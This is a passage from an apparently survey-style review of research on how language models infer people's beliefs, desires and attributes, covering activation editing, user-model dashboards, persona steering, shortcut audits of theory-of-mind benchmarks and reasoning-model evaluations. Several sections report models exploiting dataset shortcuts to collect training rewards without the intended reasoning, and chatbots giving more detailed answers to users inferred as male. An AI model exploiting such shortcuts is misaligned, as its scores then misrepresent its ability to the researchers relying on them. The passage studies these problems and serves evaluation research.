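2. The belief channel compares those walks with five recent ones and estimates whether the person believes each place is open. If someone has suddenly stopped going to a favourite café, they may think it has closed.
3. The last part of the network predicts the destination from the two channels and the current route.

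Earlier walks can affect the prediction only through the two channels. To make an edit, the researchers overwrite one channel, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the third step.

Editing desires worked well. Halfway along the route, the researchers replaced the pedestrian's desires with those of someone who wanted a different activity. The probability the network gave to places for that activity rose by an average of 13 to 34 percentage points, depending on the replacement and whether the network had seen that pedestrian in training.

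Edits to beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked the person's actual destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation walks to a place they believe is closed. The pedestrian would instead go to another place for the same activity, but less than half of the lost probability moved to those places.

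The network probably responds so weakly to belief edits because its predictions barely depend on the belief channel. Pedestrians had at most five false beliefs each, and a version without the channel predicted destinations with accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The current route also reveals a lot about the destination, and the network gets that information without using either channel.

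Doering and colleagues then gave the simulated pedestrians the same edited beliefs or desires and let them choose a destination again. The network's top prediction matched the new destination 6 to 22% of the time, and its top five predictions included it 33 to 47% of the time. Picking places at random would give about 4% and 21%. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong, because the pedestrians' choices are partly random.

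The researchers conclude that desire edits carry over to behaviour better than belief edits. The agreement scores support this only in a second version of the simulation, in which pedestrians had up to 12 false beliefs. In that version, the top five guesses included the new destination in 43% of cases for familiar pedestrians and 47% for new ones after desire edits, compared with 35% and 37% after belief edits. In the original version, the figures were 33% and 36% after desire edits and 37% and 35% after belief edits, so neither kind of edit had a clear advantage.

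It is also unclear whether the channels make predictions more accurate. A comparison network was trained on the same information about beliefs and desires but could use the earlier walks directly. When familiar pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were new to both networks, the network with channels identified the destination from the full route in 51.9% of cases, compared with 43.6% for the other network. In another set of runs, on more familiar beliefs, the comparison network was more accurate, at 25.3% compared with 19.6%. Doering and colleagues therefore present editing as the main benefit of the channels. Training also required every pedestrian's true beliefs and desires, which nobody has for real people. The researchers suggest using indirect evidence instead, such as a route that changes only after a transport company announces a disruption.

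### A dashboard of what a chatbot has inferred

A chatbot forms a user model, which is what it has inferred about the person it is talking to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a system that lets users see and change this model. TalkTuner runs on Meta's Llama-2-13B (2023). A panel beside the chat shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence level for each. Users can set an attribute themselves, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

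The panel depends on probes, like those that read characters' beliefs from stories. Chen and colleagues had language models role-play thousands of conversations with users of known age, gender, education or status. After the last message, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained probes on the activations at the last word. To change an attribute, the system shifts the activations in ten layers while the model writes its answer, using a second set of probes trained on the user's last message without the added words.

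The first set identified users in test conversations slightly more accurately (94 to 98%, compared with 91 to 96%), but the second set was better at changing the model's answers. To test this, the researchers asked the model 30 questions about each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated answers for two contrasting users. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users on 93 to 100% of questions with the second set and 80 to 93% with the first. As with the belief labels that Steele and colleagues studied, the best signal for reading an attribute was not the best one for changing it.

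Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though the groups were small. Most participants were students or researchers, so they may not be typical users.

The panel was sometimes wrong about the user but still helped explain the chatbot's answers. One man, who had not mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model was treating him as a woman.

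Participants liked being able to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to control it (6.0). Five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. The controls also revealed bias, as three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that gave better answers didn't match who she was.

### Comparing prompts, probes and sparse autoencoders

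TalkTuner changes the model's impression of somebody else, whereas *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) changes the person the model is playing. It uses Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, and compares prompts and probes with a third method, the sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number tends to stand for a recognisable idea, or "feature", which a language model labels. To steer the model, researchers raise or lower a feature, such as one for risk-taking, and convert the list back into activations.

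In one task, 40 simulated people chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of a larger reward. Someone indifferent to risk would start gambling once the reward passes 100 tokens. The table shows the reward at which the simulated people started gambling.

| Intervention | Reward at which they began to gamble |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Prompt describing them as "barely" risk-taking | no change |
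| Prompt describing them as "slightly" risk-taking | 20 to 25 |
| Prompt with worked examples of risky or safe choices | 97 to 101 |
| Prompt to reason before choosing | about 140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, moderate setting | about 75 |
| Sparse autoencoder, stronger setting | 65 to 70 |
| Probe | any target from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 |

Changing one word in the prompt had either no effect or an extreme one, while steering with the probe allowed almost gradual adjustment. The probe may not control risk-taking in general, though. Fan and colleagues trained it on activations from the same gambling task and labelled each example with the choice the model made, so it may detect only that the model is about to choose the gamble. If it captures a general attitude to risk, the same edit should also make the simulated person choose riskier investments or leave later for the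 airport.

Another task, in which simulated people could accept or reject a share of 100 tokens, raises a similar doubt. Neither side got anything after a rejection, and the researchers treated accepting a low offer as a sign of altruism. But a completely selfish person would also accept, because a few tokens are better than none, so this task can't show that the "altruism" edit made anyone more generous. Prompting was also more competitive with editing here, since worked examples with reasoning moved the lowest acceptable offer between about 10 and 40 tokens.

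On creative tasks, good prompts often worked better than the sparse autoencoder. When the simulated people listed uses for a brick, five language models scored the answers on a ten-point scale. Asking the simulated people to reason first raised their average score by 1.52 points, while the autoencoder lowered it by 0.23. For improvements to a stapler, the autoencoder raised scores by 0.45, compared with 0.59 for a prompt that combined a creative persona with reasoning. The probe could move creativity scores from about 4.0 to 8.2, but GPT-5 had both labelled the probe's training examples and judged these results, so some of the change may reflect GPT-5's biases.

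Fan and colleagues argue that activation methods still have an advantage because they show which ideas are active inside the model. But the feature labels are hard to interpret. One of the strongest features during the brick task was for the Russian word for "brick", and a feature for refusing unethical requests was active during the gambling task. As with probes, finding a feature doesn't show that it affected the model's choice.

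### When an edit changes the wrong thing

Testing only whether the intended change occurred will miss side effects. When Chen and colleagues asked TalkTuner's model about travelling to Hawaii, its answer included both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights. The user's income has no effect on which flights exist, though it would have been reasonable to mention cheaper connections first. A participant who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after making the same change.

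Some edits may have the opposite problem and change the tone without changing the inference. If someone tells a chatbot that the user is a child, GPT-4 may be able to identify the edited answer from simpler vocabulary and a few exclamation marks alone, even if the chatbot still advises the child to hire a car. The 30 questions about each attribute were chosen because their answers might vary with it, so high scores show that the edits had a relevant effect. They don't show whether that effect was on style or reasoning, or whether the facts in the answers changed.

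A better test would mix three kinds of question. For the first kind, the answer should change because of what the attribute implies, such as whether the user can hire a car. For the second, only the wording should change, such as when explaining why the sky is blue. For the third, the answer should stay the same, such as whether an airline flies direct to Honolulu. An edit that affected only the tone would fail on the first kind, and the Hawaii edit would fail on the third.

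Side effects are hard to avoid because traits overlap inside the network. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model represents each attribute independently, although changing the education it attributes to someone could easily change the age or income it attributes to them too. Fan and colleagues warn that boosting one feature may activate others and that boosting it too strongly produces nonsense, and they describe choosing the right strength as "more art than standardized practice".

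### Who gets to edit the profile?

TalkTuner covers only four attributes, all chosen in advance, and a user may be more interested in an inference outside that set. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would let people search for such inferences and change them. Suppose a user notices that an assistant keeps recommending low-salt recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror would search past conversations and the model's activations, and might find that the assistant has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. The user could then suppress that inference and see whether the recommendations change.

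Huang and colleagues present Latent Mirror as a speculative design and have not built it. The methods it would need are still unreliable. Edits to activations often work less well on conversations unlike those used to develop them, and a language model asked to describe activations may invent an explanation. The user might then "correct" an illness that the assistant had never inferred and leave the real cause in place.

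Showing people their profiles also carries risks. Huang and colleagues note that models can already infer sensitive facts such as income and location from harmless-looking text, and that companies could use them for advertising or to tailor persuasive messages. Doering and colleagues give the example of a government or company using people's movements to predict dissent or ill health. They add that the EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education. They want to know three things before anyone uses such a model on real people: whether its predictions could do harm even when accurate, whether those people can challenge the predictions, and whether they know the model is being used on them.

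Editable profiles add a risk of manipulation, because someone can try many changes and keep the one that has the desired effect. In the GenMinds example, opposition to surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2 when the simulated person believes the system is transparent. A city council could respond by making its cameras more accountable, or it could leave them unchanged and run a campaign saying they are accountable, since the graph predicts the same fall either way.

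Huang and colleagues say that interfaces of this kind should respect people's rights to see, correct, erase and transfer their data. Correcting an attribute may require users to disclose personal information, and one TalkTuner participant pointed out that a poorer user might be uncomfortable having to mark their own status as low. Erasure is even harder, because setting an attribute in TalkTuner overrides the model's inference while it writes but leaves the messages that led to the inference in the conversation. When the user removes the setting, the model can infer the same thing again.

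## Whether training teaches mental-state reasoning or shortcuts

Most of the systems described so far supply structure from outside each time the model answers. The alternative is to train the model to work out people's beliefs and goals without this help. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers to a set of questions more probable. Those answers can include worked reasoning, but in the main study below they are only labels. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that match the answer key. Training then makes whatever the model wrote in its rewarded attempts more likely, including any reasoning before the answer, even if that reasoning was unsound.

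Neither method checks the beliefs the model attributes to a character, just as ToMA's training kept any description of a partner that led to a good conversation, accurate or not. A model can therefore get a perfect score by using a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives the right answers without the reasoning the question was meant to test.

### A rule that scores 99%

Zhong and colleagues began to suspect shortcuts when they trained a model on HiToM. It answered more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly but only 89.5% of first- and second-order questions, which should be easier because they involve fewer nested beliefs. Its written reasoning was also incoherent. When asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are, a model trained on such data considered only what Jack had seen, then attached Nathan's and Emma's names to the result.

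A simple rule explains the scores. The rule is to answer with the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves the room. For the beans, only Nathan's exit matters. The rule works if Nathan leaves before the others, because he can't know about later moves. It fails if Jack leaves first and Nathan then watches somebody move the beans. Yet it gets 99% of HiToM's third- and fourth-order questions right, so the benchmark must contain very few cases like that.

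Zhong and colleagues then audited eight datasets. They showed a language model a sample of questions and answers, asked it to propose rules for predicting the answers, wrote each rule as a short program and tested it on other questions. They flagged a dataset if any rule beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also flagged it if features such as an option's length predicted too well whether that option was correct. They flagged four datasets, including ExploreToM, a collection of stories that a program generated to be difficult for language models.

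| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | Name the object's location when the first person in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Say that someone knows a fact if their name appears in the short version of the conversation; reject any option that contains "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
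| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% |

The ToMi result doesn't show that ToMi's belief questions have a shortcut. ToMi also asks where an object really is, to check whether the listener followed the story, and someone who answers by naming the last container is correct for the right reason. These companion questions do, however, let a model in training collect rewards without thinking about beliefs.

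The rules also scored over 10 points higher than GPT-4o without extra training, so GPT-4o was not applying them consistently. Zhong and colleagues consider the flagged datasets acceptable for testing models but are concerned about training on them.

They found that belief questions are easier to answer with shortcuts than questions about intentions. The answer to a belief question is often a place that the story mentions, so a model can find it by tracking the object instead of reasoning about the person. Yi and colleagues reached a similar view of these benchmarks when they separated record-keeping from belief reasoning. Questions about attitude require more than tracking objects. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and then a banana is moved away from him. To work out how he feels, the model has to combine the move with what he wants. However, the comparison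 is between whole datasets, which also differ in other ways. OpenToM asks where characters think objects are, and it passed the audit, so careful construction may protect belief questions from shortcuts too.

OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, none of which was made for this study, all passed the audit for shortcuts. OpenToM consists of stories that a language model wrote based on the Sally-Anne test, with characters who have likes and dislikes. ToMATO uses conversations between language models playing characters who have different information. Zhong and colleagues call all four "shortcut-free" but acknowledge that their audit may have missed some shortcuts.

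### Training with and without written reasoning

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the four datasets that passed. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer earned one point for being correct and one for using the right format. Training favoured answers that scored above the average of the eight. In another version, the model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

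| | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 89.1 | 90.0 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on OpenToM and 3 on ToMATO, which gives the reported average of 7%. More than half of the OpenToM gain came from questions about attitude, one of seven categories. The model answered 76% of attitude questions correctly with written reasoning and 36% without it. The 36% is the same as its score before training and barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The average gain across the other six categories was 5.5 points.

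Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 6 points on OpenToM, 2 on ToMATO and an average of about 7 on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. On OpenToM, almost all of the advantage on belief questions came from second-order ones. But the supervised model wasn't trained to write out its reasoning, and reinforcement learning without reasoning did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both datasets in the table, so the advantage may come mostly from the reasoning. Supervised training on worked examples would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, but Zhong and colleagues left it out because such examples are expensive to collect.

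They also tested whether the trained models relied on the facts that should determine the answer. They had GPT-5 make small edits to the stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike", that were meant to reverse the right answer. On OpenToM, the edits reduced accuracy from 83% to 66% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 89% to 81% for the model trained with reinforcement learning with reasoning. This is good evidence that the reinforcement-learning model was more sensitive to the relevant facts, although some edits left the right answer ambiguous. The supervised model's large drop also suggests that OpenToM contains regularities the audit didn't catch.

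About half of the errors that remained after reinforcement learning involved losing track of the person or object in question. For example, the model treated a question about what Joseph thinks Sergio believes as one about Joseph's own belief. The researchers therefore added a reward that the model earned only if it correctly stated, at every level of a question, whose mind the question was about and what that person was thinking about. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to training a model to write a structured representation. It raised accuracy by less than two points on each dataset, to 90.6% on OpenToM and 91.9% on ToMATO.

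### The same model with a different result

A year earlier, Sarangi and Salam (2025) had reached a much more negative conclusion in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B using reinforcement learning with written reasoning. They trained on all seven possible combinations of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 examples from each dataset included. They held out OpenToM, HiToM's fourth-order questions and the FANToM questions that ask for a list of people.

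Each model improved greatly on the kinds of question it had practised. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on its two-choice belief questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. But the same model scored 40.9% on the list questions about the same conversations, slightly below the 43.0% that the untrained model scored when told to reason step by step. A model that had learned to work out who heard what should have been able to list those people. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained one.

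The HiToM results show the shortcut most clearly. After training on the first three orders, the model scored 73% on first-order questions, 78% on second-order, 87% on third-order and 94% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut its first-order accuracy from 66% to 35%. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting patterns in the templates. They did not identify the pattern, but the rule about the first person's exit would explain why accuracy rose with question order.

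They do not report how the length of the model's reasoning changed. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), Lu and colleagues (2025) found in a separate study of small models that reasoning "collapsed" under this kind of training.

Training data is a more likely explanation than method for the difference between the two studies. Model size can't explain it, since both used the same 7-billion-parameter model. Zhong and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Sarangi and Salam, two to three times as many examples per dataset, and a 40 times higher learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. But when they trained on ExploreToM with their own method, they got almost the same result as Sarangi and Salam.

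| Trained on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | HiToM |
|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | 57.5 → 85.1 | 44.4 → 37.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 62.0 → 94.3 | 43.6 → 35.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without reasoning lowered accuracy on HiToM by similar amounts. Training on ExploreToM also lowered the logical consistency of the written reasoning, as scored by language-model judges, from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while training on OpenToM raised it from 4.2 to 8.3. The choice of data therefore seems to explain most of the decline that Sarangi and Salam found.

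Whether better data teach a general ability is less clear. Zhong and colleagues' 89% on OpenToM comes from a model trained on other OpenToM questions, whereas Sarangi and Salam's models had never seen that dataset. The closest comparison is the OpenToM-trained model's score on ToMATO, which rose from 67.5% to 70.4%. That 2.9-point gain is only slightly larger than the 2.6 points by which Sarangi and Salam's best model beat the untrained model on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues also report a 9-point gain on ExploreToM, but simple rules can answer most of that dataset's questions.

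The trained model did generalise well to less distant problems. After training on only first-order OpenToM questions, it scored 74% on second-order ones, up from 46% before training. When GPT-5 rewrote the household stories to take place in hospitals, museums and airports, the trained model's accuracy fell by about one point, while the supervised model's fell by seven. The trained model had evidently learned more than specific words and places, though the rewritten stories kept the same underlying logic. Neither study trained a model larger than 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models would generalise further.

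### Do reasoning models do better?

Companies train reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, mostly using mathematics and programming problems. Gong and colleagues compared five such models with ordinary models from the same families on HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench, which covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

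| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench and lower in every comparison on ToMATO. On HiToM, wrong answers tended to come after very long reasoning. Raising o3's effort setting from lowest to highest cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%. Forcing Qwen3-8B to answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions about other minds.

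The limit on output length may explain the effect instead. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If the limit cut off some responses before they reached an answer, they were presumably marked wrong. Higher effort would then lower accuracy by making the model reach the limit more often, and forcing an early answer would raise accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would show how much of the effect remains.

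Gong and colleagues also removed HiToM's 15 answer options, so the models had to supply the location themselves. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the published example, the model given options searched for reasons to support one of them, which the researchers call an option-matching shortcut. Without options, it followed the story step by step. Checking 15 options also takes a lot of text, so the output limit may have contributed here too.

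They then hid the options until the model had finished reasoning. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where questions such as why one child smiled at another have many plausible answers, and the model might settle on one that isn't listed. The options on such questions offer a shortcut, but they also show the model what kind of answer is expected.

De Haan and colleagues used a different test and came to a more favourable view of reasoning models. They wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's altered ones, so that models could not have memorised them, and gave up to two points for each answer and its explanation. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning mode off, Anthropic's Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked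 why, it changed its answer. Across the 14 questions about altered stories, Claude earned 71% of the available points with reasoning on and 50% with it off.

This fits de Haan and colleagues' claim that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. They base this partly on 2025 research by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at solving problems they could already solve in some attempts. But Claude was the only model the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, and 14 questions are very few.

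Four of those questions used transparent containers or objects placed on top of containers, two of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on in Ullman's tests. Claude scored zero on all four, with or without reasoning. GPT-5 got half marks on the two about transparency and zero on the others. De Haan and colleagues think these questions are hard because the solver must picture the scene, and that may be true. But Claude also seems to have used a shortcut in one case, where it called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the standard answer. It appears to have recognised a familiar type of puzzle instead of checking what the character could see.

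The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gong and colleagues measured average accuracy on large multiple-choice benchmarks, while de Haan and colleagues used a few altered stories that models mostly completed in their own words. Reasoning models also did better in Gong and colleagues' tests when the answer options were removed. They found that long reasoning did the most harm on HiToM, but a crude rule scores 95% on that dataset, so careful reasoning has little advantage there.

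A model's average accuracy can also stay the same while its bias changes. In results from the thought-tracing study, reprinted by De Haan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 64.0% at both low and high effort settings. Raising the effort increased its accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered it on true-belief questions from 65.5% to 28.5%. Neither study tested a model newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about later reasoning models.

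### What language statistics can explain

Another way to look for shortcuts is to ask how far a model can get just by learning which words tend to follow which. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families. They used 12 stories in which, for example, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, with John either present or absent. Each story had 16 versions, which varied what John knew, the order in which the text mentioned the locations, and whether it ended "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings:

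log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log odds are about 1.1. Positive log odds mean the model favours the original location. Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different log odds depending on whether John had seen the move. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who each completed one story. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an accuracy gain of about 8 percentage points.

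Trott and colleagues then predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds. Adding whether John saw the move improved the prediction for all 41 models, which would not happen if language statistics fully explained how people respond. John's knowledge also affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location when the last sentence used "thinks" rather than "looks for", whatever John had seen. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. Writers may use "thinks" more often when a belief is doubtful or wrong, and a reader or a model can learn that association without working out what John knows. Relying on it makes answers more accurate when John's belief is false but less accurate when it is true.

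These results suggest that statistics learned from text can produce some, but not all, of the pattern of answers that psychologists look for. The results apply only to the models in the sample, which excluded the strongest closed ones, and performance was still improving with model size. If a larger model matched people, that would show that text can in principle be enough for this task, but not that people learn it that way, since the models were already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

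### What a score is supposed to show

People can misread what a benchmark measures even when it has no shortcuts. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue that many social benchmarks come without a stated theory of the ability they test. Readers then take a high score on a narrow task as evidence of the whole ability, which the paper calls a "validity illusion". For example, psychologists commonly distinguish understanding what people believe, know and intend from understanding what they feel. False-belief tests cover only the first, but researchers often report the results as theory of mind in general.

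The paper draws on Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, who argued that what must be defended is the chain of inferences from someone's answers to a score, from the score to similar tasks, and from those tasks to behaviour elsewhere, rather than the validity of the test in itself. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose that each benchmark come with a short document, the Theory Trace Card, that sets out the argument for these inferences. For HiToM, the card might include the following entries.

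- **Ability:** theory of mind, understood as reasoning about what people believe, know, intend and feel.
- **Parts tested:** beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to the fourth order.
- **Task:** choose an object's location from 15 options after reading a story in which people come and go.
- **What the score supports:** claims about tracking nested beliefs in such stories, but not about emotions or conduct.

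Researchers could write cards for existing benchmarks without changing the benchmarks or agreeing on one theory, and the cards would discourage the broadest claims. But all four entries would have looked just as reasonable before anyone discovered the rule about Nathan's exit, which breaks the link between a right answer and the ability to track nested beliefs. Finding such a fault takes an audit. An audit would not show, however, that a perfect score on HiToM doesn't establish whether the model would notice that Nathan was upset.

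## Whether a correct belief attribution governs behaviour

A language model can correctly state what someone believes and then predict that person's behaviour as if they believed something else. Suppose a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model is asked whether she is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. She can't see inside the can, so she doesn't know about the mould, she will pay, and paying is reasonable. The last two answers follow from the first, but many models get only the first right.

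*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this gap. Language models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories, and the benchmark keeps the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the reader must infer from everyday knowledge that the character is unaware of something. An updated version covers 21 models, the newest being GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them. Guessing would score 50%.

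| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Asking a model to reason doesn't reliably help. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control instead of offering to help. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer because it assumed the neighbour knew or suspected there was a snake.

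Gu and colleagues got better results with a reminder, which put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt before the question about behaviour. GPT-4o's score on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude's from 67.0% to 96.9%. The reminder contained only what the model had already inferred, so these models had evidently been failing to use a belief they could attribute. When the question was whether the behaviour was reasonable, Claude's score rose to 84.1% but GPT-4o's only to 42.2%.

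The awareness scores may, however, overstate how well models infer what a character knows. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Even Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8%. Adding matching stories in which Mary does know about the mould, like the true-belief stories that Gandhi and colleagues used, would show whether models default to "no". The third question can also be read another way, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever Mary knows. That could explain why several models score far below chance, although Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently.

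### How much of the gap closes with help

A model may lack the reasoning to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to tell these explanations apart by giving three small open models different kinds of help. In one condition, the prompt included an answered question from the same family of scenarios. In another, they trained a small set of added weights on that answered question for three steps, then reset them before the next test. Each cell gives accuracy on behaviour, then on reasonableness.

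| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50.7 / 74.0 | 28.9 / 26.2 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Told to think step by step | 46.6 / 74.4 | 32.7 / 38.3 | 71.8 / 8.0 |
| Reminder | 62.0 / 85.4 | 63.2 / 34.0 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Answered example | 60.5 / 45.4 | 66.0 / 14.0 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Brief training | 55.0 / 74.5 | 37.1 / 26.4 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and brief training | 66.4 / 86.4 | 69.7 / 33.7 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

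Without help, Llama answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but averaged only 51.5% over all three question types, so it did far worse overall on the other two. The reminder more than doubled its score on behaviour, and brief training added a little more. Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap is recoverable. They also point out that an intervention may succeed even if the model lacked some of the necessary knowledge beforehand, or fail even if the model was capable.

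With an answered example, Llama's score on the behaviour question rose by 37 points, but its score on the reasonableness question fell by 12. Qwen showed the same pattern. If the example had taught the models to take Mary's ignorance into account, both scores should have risen. The example may have led the models to favour certain answers without improving their reasoning, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated this effect.

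The size of the gap also depends on how researchers obtain an answer. Gu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write its choice, and it scored 25.3% on behaviour and 23.4% on reasonableness. Saxena and colleagues took whichever option the model gave the higher probability, and the same model scored 50.7% and 74.0%. Their method also seems not to let the models write out their reasoning before choosing, which may be why telling them to think step by step made so little difference.

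Two of the other prompts are closer to a structured representation. One is a simplified version of SymbolicToM, a 2023 system that tracks characters' beliefs in a graph. With this prompt, the model lists each change with its time, the person, the belief and the evidence, then answers from the list. The other filters by perspective, so the model first lists what each character could observe and infer. Each cell shows overall accuracy on HiToM, then on OpenToM.

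| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40.7 / 40.5 | 41.4 / 42.5 | 32.6 / 35.6 |
| Belief graph | 43.0 / 42.7 | 47.5 / 48.8 | 25.7 / 28.9 |
| Perspective filter | 38.8 / 45.6 | 41.8 / 48.1 | 31.7 / 34.4 |
| Answered examples | 60.6 / 60.4 | 60.3 / 56.4 | 39.5 / 28.9 |

The belief graph raised Llama's scores by about six points and lowered GPT-oss's by about seven. But these figures don't show how much either prompt narrows the gap between stating a belief and using it. HiToM has no separate questions for the two abilities, and on OpenToM the gap was at most 8.5 points to begin with. Saxena and colleagues did not run the two prompts on SimpleToM, where the gap is large.

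A model that writes its own belief graph may also get it wrong. Researchers avoided this problem on DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over five scenes, by giving models a correct table of each person's belief, emotion, intention and action in every scene. In one story, a hotel's business analyst becomes suspicious of some guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later catches a member of staff tampering with the inventory. One question asks how the analyst's belief changes across the story. The table should have made such questions fairly easy, but overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss, with seven or eight options per question. Like Gemini in LIRAS without the Bayesian program, these models lacked a reliable procedure for using the correct information they had.

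### Acting on another agent's beliefs

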